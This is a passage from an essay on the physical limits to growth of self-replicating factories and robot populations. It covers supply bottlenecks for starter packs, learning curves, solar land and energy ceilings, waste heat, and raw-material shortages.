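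The five-week estimate also leaves out making the most difficult components. Feynman's Autofacs depend on "starter packs" of about a kilogram each, which contain their electronics and everything else that isn't steel. He imagines a thousand Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after one year and a billion after three. Outside factories would have to supply a billion starter packs, with deliveries doubling every five weeks. One commenter argued that most of the effort of making an Autofac goes into its starter pack, although the pack is a small part of its weight. If the factories that make the packs can double only once a year, the Autofacs can't double any faster once they are using the whole supply.

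Miniaturisation could therefore speed up some workshops considerably, but the five-week figure is for a metalworking shop with an unlimited supply of electronics. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that self-copying machines make commercial sense only at microscopic size, because large ones copy themselves so slowly that they risk becoming obsolete first. Microscopic machines would need components that nobody knows how to make yet. The argument is also weaker for an economy that improves its designs as it grows, since old factories can make the parts for better new ones.

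### How many robots the Earth could support

Sunlight and the space to collect it eventually limit growth on Earth. Forethought estimates that the planet could support 100 trillion humanoid robots. About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and 5 percent of that would power that many robots if each needed 100 watts, like a human body.

People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar apply their learning curves to this increase. In the slowest case, where the growth rate doubles with every five doublings of the stock, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days. In the middle case, it falls to a few hours. In the fastest case, it falls to less than a second, which means only that the curve can't be extended that far. They use the calculation to argue that robots could reach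 doubling times of days or weeks before energy limits their growth.

But 30 doublings of the robot population would double the economy far fewer than 30 times, because robots start from almost nothing. The world uses about 18 terawatts of energy. Binder estimates that his thin panels would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms, forests and cities. That is about 330 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings. It is also less than the 10,000 terawatts that Forethought's 100 trillion robots would need to run, not counting power for factories.

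The learning curves give a much smaller speedup over these eight doublings. If the first takes a year and costs halve every three doublings, the ninth would take about eight weeks. If costs halve only every five doublings, it would take four months. More efficient machines or panels at sea would allow a few more doublings. But if people let panels cover only a tenth of the land, the energy supply could double just five times.

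Fusion or other nuclear power would avoid the shortage of land but not the limit on total energy use, because all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Producing 10,000 terawatts this way would release heat equal to about 8 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm it by roughly 5°C even without feedbacks such as melting ice. Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to set the final limit, both because of this heat and because living bodies show that capable machines can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

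Raw materials could still slow growth before then, as miners turn to poorer ores. Binder's solar power system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and different panel designs could probably avoid caesium. At 1,000 terawatts, the panels would cover about a sixth of all land, and the system would contain copper equal to nine tenths of known reserves. The panels last only a year, so robots would also have to recover the metals from old panels or mine more.

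Growth would slow before all the usable land was taken, because builders would use the sunniest and most convenient sites first. Suppose the economy would double every month if land were unlimited, but its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of usable land already taken. Going from an eighth of the land to a quarter would then take 1.2 months, and going from a quarter to half would take 1.6. Going from half to nine tenths, which is less than one doubling, would take more than three months. Davidson and Hadshar note that an economy already close to its limits when fast growth begins has less time to accelerate and reaches a lower peak growth rate.

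The small number of doublings also limits how much time learning can save. If the energy supply doubled once a year, eight doublings would take eight years. If learning halved costs every three doublings, the same eight would take about four years. The first few doublings would take most of that time, because learning would not yet have made much difference.
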